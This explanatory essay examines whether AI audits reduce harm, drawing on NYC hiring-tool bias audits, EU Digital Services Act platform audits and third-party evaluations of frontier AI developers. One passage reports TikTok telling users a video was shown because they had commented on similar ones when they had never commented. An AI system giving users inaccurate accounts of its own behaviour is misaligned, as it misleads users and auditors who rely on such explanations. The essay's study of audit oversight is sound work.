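An audit reduces harm only if it finds a real fault and the company then changes something that matters. Most published evidence on AI audits covers whether they took place and what they found. Much less covers what companies changed, and hardly any covers whether harm fell.

### Missing audits in New York

New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. About four months later, 155 students at Cornell University searched 391 employers' websites for the audits and for the notices that employers must give candidates. They searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

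It would be wrong to conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law, because nobody outside them knows how many it covers. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself which side of the line it is on. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

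- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
- It had an audit and chose not to publish it.
- It sends candidates the notice by email or post.
- It posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are breaches and others are not. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can confirm compliance but can't confirm a breach. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied. Of those, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law changed what that last employer did without any audit taking place.

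The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of less educated workers, but a larger search had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Audits are supposed to be yearly, but they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

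In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

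Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a company that sells bias audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists that the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. The 17 problems concerned matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and the data. They are only potential violations, and a sample of companies already known to have posted something can't show how many others broke the law. But the gap between the city's one and the state auditors' 17 is good evidence that the city's reviewers missed things.

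The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action against any employer when they published their study earlier in 2025.

### What the bias audits reported

New York's bias audits are evaluations because the law sets no pass mark, but an impact ratio below 0.8 can still draw attention as possible evidence of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8. In the larger collection, however, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

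These results are less contradictory than they look. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, the chance that a set of 30 contained at least one low ratio would be

1 − 0.977^30 = 50%

The comparison is rough because one report can contain several audits, but it shows how an employer could describe the data as 98% favourable while a critic could describe much the same data as 50% unfavourable.

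The published results probably look better than the unpublished ones. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work*, a companion to the Cornell study, said many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

Employers have a financial reason to withhold an unfavorable audit. Wright and colleagues estimate that a year without a posted audit would cost an employer at most about $550,000, at $1,500 a day, whereas publishing a low impact ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

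Missing data makes even the published ratios doubtful. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an employer knows of 100 female applicants, of whom the tool selected 40, and the tool selected 45% of men. The women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the true figures would be:

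- selection rate for women = 40 / 120 = 0.33
- impact ratio for women = 0.33 / 0.45 = 0.74

If the tool had selected all 20, women would have had a higher selection rate than men. The researchers did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8, but that case is unlikely because it puts all the applicants with missing data into one group. If those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known applicants, the figure would fall to 28%.

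Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. The law requires dividing each group's selection rate by the highest one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of audits contained one that did. This was usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when finding the highest rate. The law also allows test data when an employer has too little of its own, and a few audits used invented applicants with randomly generated scores.

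One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Results for Europe's largest platforms

The yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are closer to audits in the ordinary sense, because the auditor checks a platform against its legal duties and must reach a conclusion on each one. The first 19 platforms and search engines published their reports in late 2024. A year later, 23 published reports, but Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published theirs by December 2025.

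Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The exceptions were X, which hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia, which hired the AI auditing firm Holistic AI. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results of the first two rounds:

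| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Negative conclusions on individual duties | 11% | 6% |

KPMG earlier counted 18 negative reports in the first round, apparently because it classified the two reports without an overall opinion differently. On either count, nearly every platform failed overall, since failing a few duties can be enough. The percentages in the last row exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

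For *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) read all 19 audit reports from the first round and noted that auditors had found material errors in nearly every platform's transparency reports, which give figures on how platforms remove content and handle complaints. Platforms also commonly failed to tell people who reported illegal content promptly what had happened, or how they could challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of conclusions on that duty were negative, up from 15%.

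These findings came from auditors who did little testing of their own. Zornetta found that most relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found that auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok used inconsistent methods with little technical depth to check duties on recommendation algorithms and advertising.

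A platform's own account of its system is weak evidence. In one study, TikTok told users that it was showing them a video because they had commented on similar ones. It gave this reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok provides explanations would have passed it.

### Duties that auditors skipped or read differently

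The most serious gaps concern duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, counted 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook, and six on which KPMG gave none for TikTok. These provisions included the central duties to assess and reduce risks to society. The auditors explained that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. An industry group that includes the big accounting firms had recommended this approach.

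Holznagel argues that nothing in the Act permits auditors to withhold a conclusion. An auditor never has all the evidence, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that the audit firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. The fear is understandable, but the public is left without an independent conclusion on the duties where a breach is most likely.

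FTI, by contrast, gave conclusions even though the Commission was also investigating X. It was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on the risk duties. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms contributed to those risks. X told FTI that it had separately assessed risks from its use of data, but did not provide the document.

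Even FTI may have been too lenient in concluding that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the Act requires, since the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view.

The big firms also avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, so EY used Meta's definitions where the Act was vague. For example, Facebook defined answering certain complaints "without undue delay" as answering within 72 hours, and EY could check whether Facebook met that limit without judging whether the limit was strict enough. FTI instead applied readability tests to decide whether X's terms were in plain language, and disclosed the benchmark.

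The Act requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on. EY did not mention the problem in its report, which Holznagel thinks was because EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require. In several reports, the big audit firms also state that they give no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. A parent would learn very little from YouTube's audit about whether its recommendations are safe for a child.

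DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms assessed the duty to let influencers label advertising. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, but all eight platforms passed. In 2025, by contrast, similar circumstances led to different overall opinions. The auditor of X and the auditor of Facebook and Instagram both had to consider many open investigations into the platforms. X received a negative overall opinion because of them, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

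### What the platforms did next

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk duties, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the next audit, it replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to the same industry group as the big accounting firms. Albert points out that BDO could be expected to follow the group's advice. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Changing auditors is legal, and some audit rules require it, but in this case the latest report no longer included a negative finding, and there was no sign that X had dealt with it.

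Other platforms probably did improve. The share of negative conclusions on recommendation algorithms fell from between 13% and 25%, depending on the duty, to zero. For manipulative design, such as interfaces that pressure people into a choice, it fell from about 26% to 5%. Auditors' habits probably don't explain all of this, because only X and AliExpress changed audit firms.

The overall fall from 11% to 6% is harder to interpret. The second round included four platforms that had not been audited before, and left out FTI's criticisms of X. KPMG also carries out audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but its analysis is fairly cautious. On the handling of illegal content, it found short-term fixes but little evidence that they last. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform with the same auditor, and the figures alone don't show whether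 Wikipedia got worse or the auditor got stricter.

It is also unclear how much the audits influenced the regulator. By KPMG's count, the Commission had opened 15 investigations after sending 58 requests for information. Three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine, which X received in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. Albert notes that such decisions rest on the Commission's own findings, although an audit can contribute background.

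### How developers respond to outside findings

Outsiders have often tested frontier models but seldom audited their developers. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier auditing, in the full sense they define, did not yet exist. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 METR carried out the first assessment in which evaluators had employee-like access to a developer's internal systems. METR's assessment was an evaluation and did not measure the developer against a published standard.

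The best evidence on what developers do with outside findings therefore comes from evaluations. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Casper, Singh and colleagues published in November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations since March 2023. The researchers narrowed down the findings in three steps:

1. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
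2. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard, judging by developers' own safety frameworks.
3. Of those, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

They found no specific and proportionate response for 154 of the 179 (86%). To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and credit the finding.

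This definition is strict, and a company that quietly repaired a fault would count as not having responded. Companies sometimes have good reasons to stay quiet, because describing a repair can help attackers find a way around it. If developers had silently dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be

(25 + 77) / 179 = 57%

instead of 14%. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer. The study is therefore strong evidence that developers seldom respond in a way the public can check, and weaker evidence that they ignore what they are told. It also doesn't establish that the 25 documented measures worked.

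Governments did little more. The researchers found that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action. They suggest formal duties to respond, repair and allow a follow-up check, like those in food, medicine and transport. X's response to FTI suggests that a duty to answer an auditor would not be enough by itself, since X met its duty by explaining why it would do nothing.

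METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to audits. Brundage and colleagues count the 2025 review of a report on sabotage among the first to reach AAL-1, their lowest level of assurance. The publicly visible changes are to the reports themselves. A more accurate report helps people decide whether to trust the model, but it does not make the model safer.

METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about automated research was more like an audit against a standard, because it compared the models with the company's own warning threshold. Anthropic could act on METR's doubts, for example by adopting any safeguards it had planned for models above the threshold.

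### Methods that few people have tried

Researchers have proposed many more ways to audit AI than anyone has tested. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents and found that 65.5% proposed or described an approach without applying an existing one. Their review includes audits that cover more than the model itself, so an audit of the hospital's X-ray model would count if it examined how doctors use the model's warnings.

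Many of these proposals lack elements that accountants and aircraft inspectors would consider basic. Only 44.8% of the documents use the word "auditor", so more than half don't explicitly assign anyone to that role. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Nearly three-quarters describe internal audits, often because outsiders could not get the data or model details. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work is closer to evaluation than to auditing.

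The documents also measure 33 different qualities, from accuracy to trust, which makes it hard to compare or combine their results. Some test less than they describe. One describes an audit of systems for diagnosing skin cancer but tests only the underlying models, so it would not detect a problem if a clinic's software cropped photographs badly before passing them on.

The review probably makes practice look less mature than it is. It relies mainly on academic databases, where accounting firms and companies' own audit teams seldom publish their work. Academics also get more credit for proposing a new method than for using an existing one.

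### Whether harm fell

None of these studies measured whether an audit reduced harm. In New York, the harm would be people losing jobs because of their race or sex. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to observe. Comparing an employer's audits from year to year is of limited help, because some of the 2024 reports seemed to reuse data from the same period as the year before, and many audits did not make clear whether the tool had changed.

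HireVue reported that it had fixed its scoring of short answers after its 2020 audit, but nobody published figures on whether more minority candidates got jobs as a result.

The researchers who ran the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat could detect such an effect because they measured emissions themselves. A similar experiment in New York would have to compare whom employers hired under strict and ordinary audits. The city would need to collect that data itself, since employers who had paid for a good result might not report a bad one.

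For the worst risks from frontier models, nobody can wait for enough incidents to make such a comparison. If a kind of disaster happened once every ten years on average and good audits halved that rate, the chance of five years without one would rise from 61% to 78%. Five years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the audits had worked.

Researchers can instead measure something that plausibly leads to harm. They could send a developer's model 1,000 prohibited requests before an audit and a comparable new set a year later, and count how many get a useful answer each time. For platforms, Solarova and colleagues propose simulating users and recording what the algorithms show them. An auditor could create accounts posing as 14-year-olds, count the advertisements that rely on profiling, and repeat the test after the platform says it has fixed the problem.
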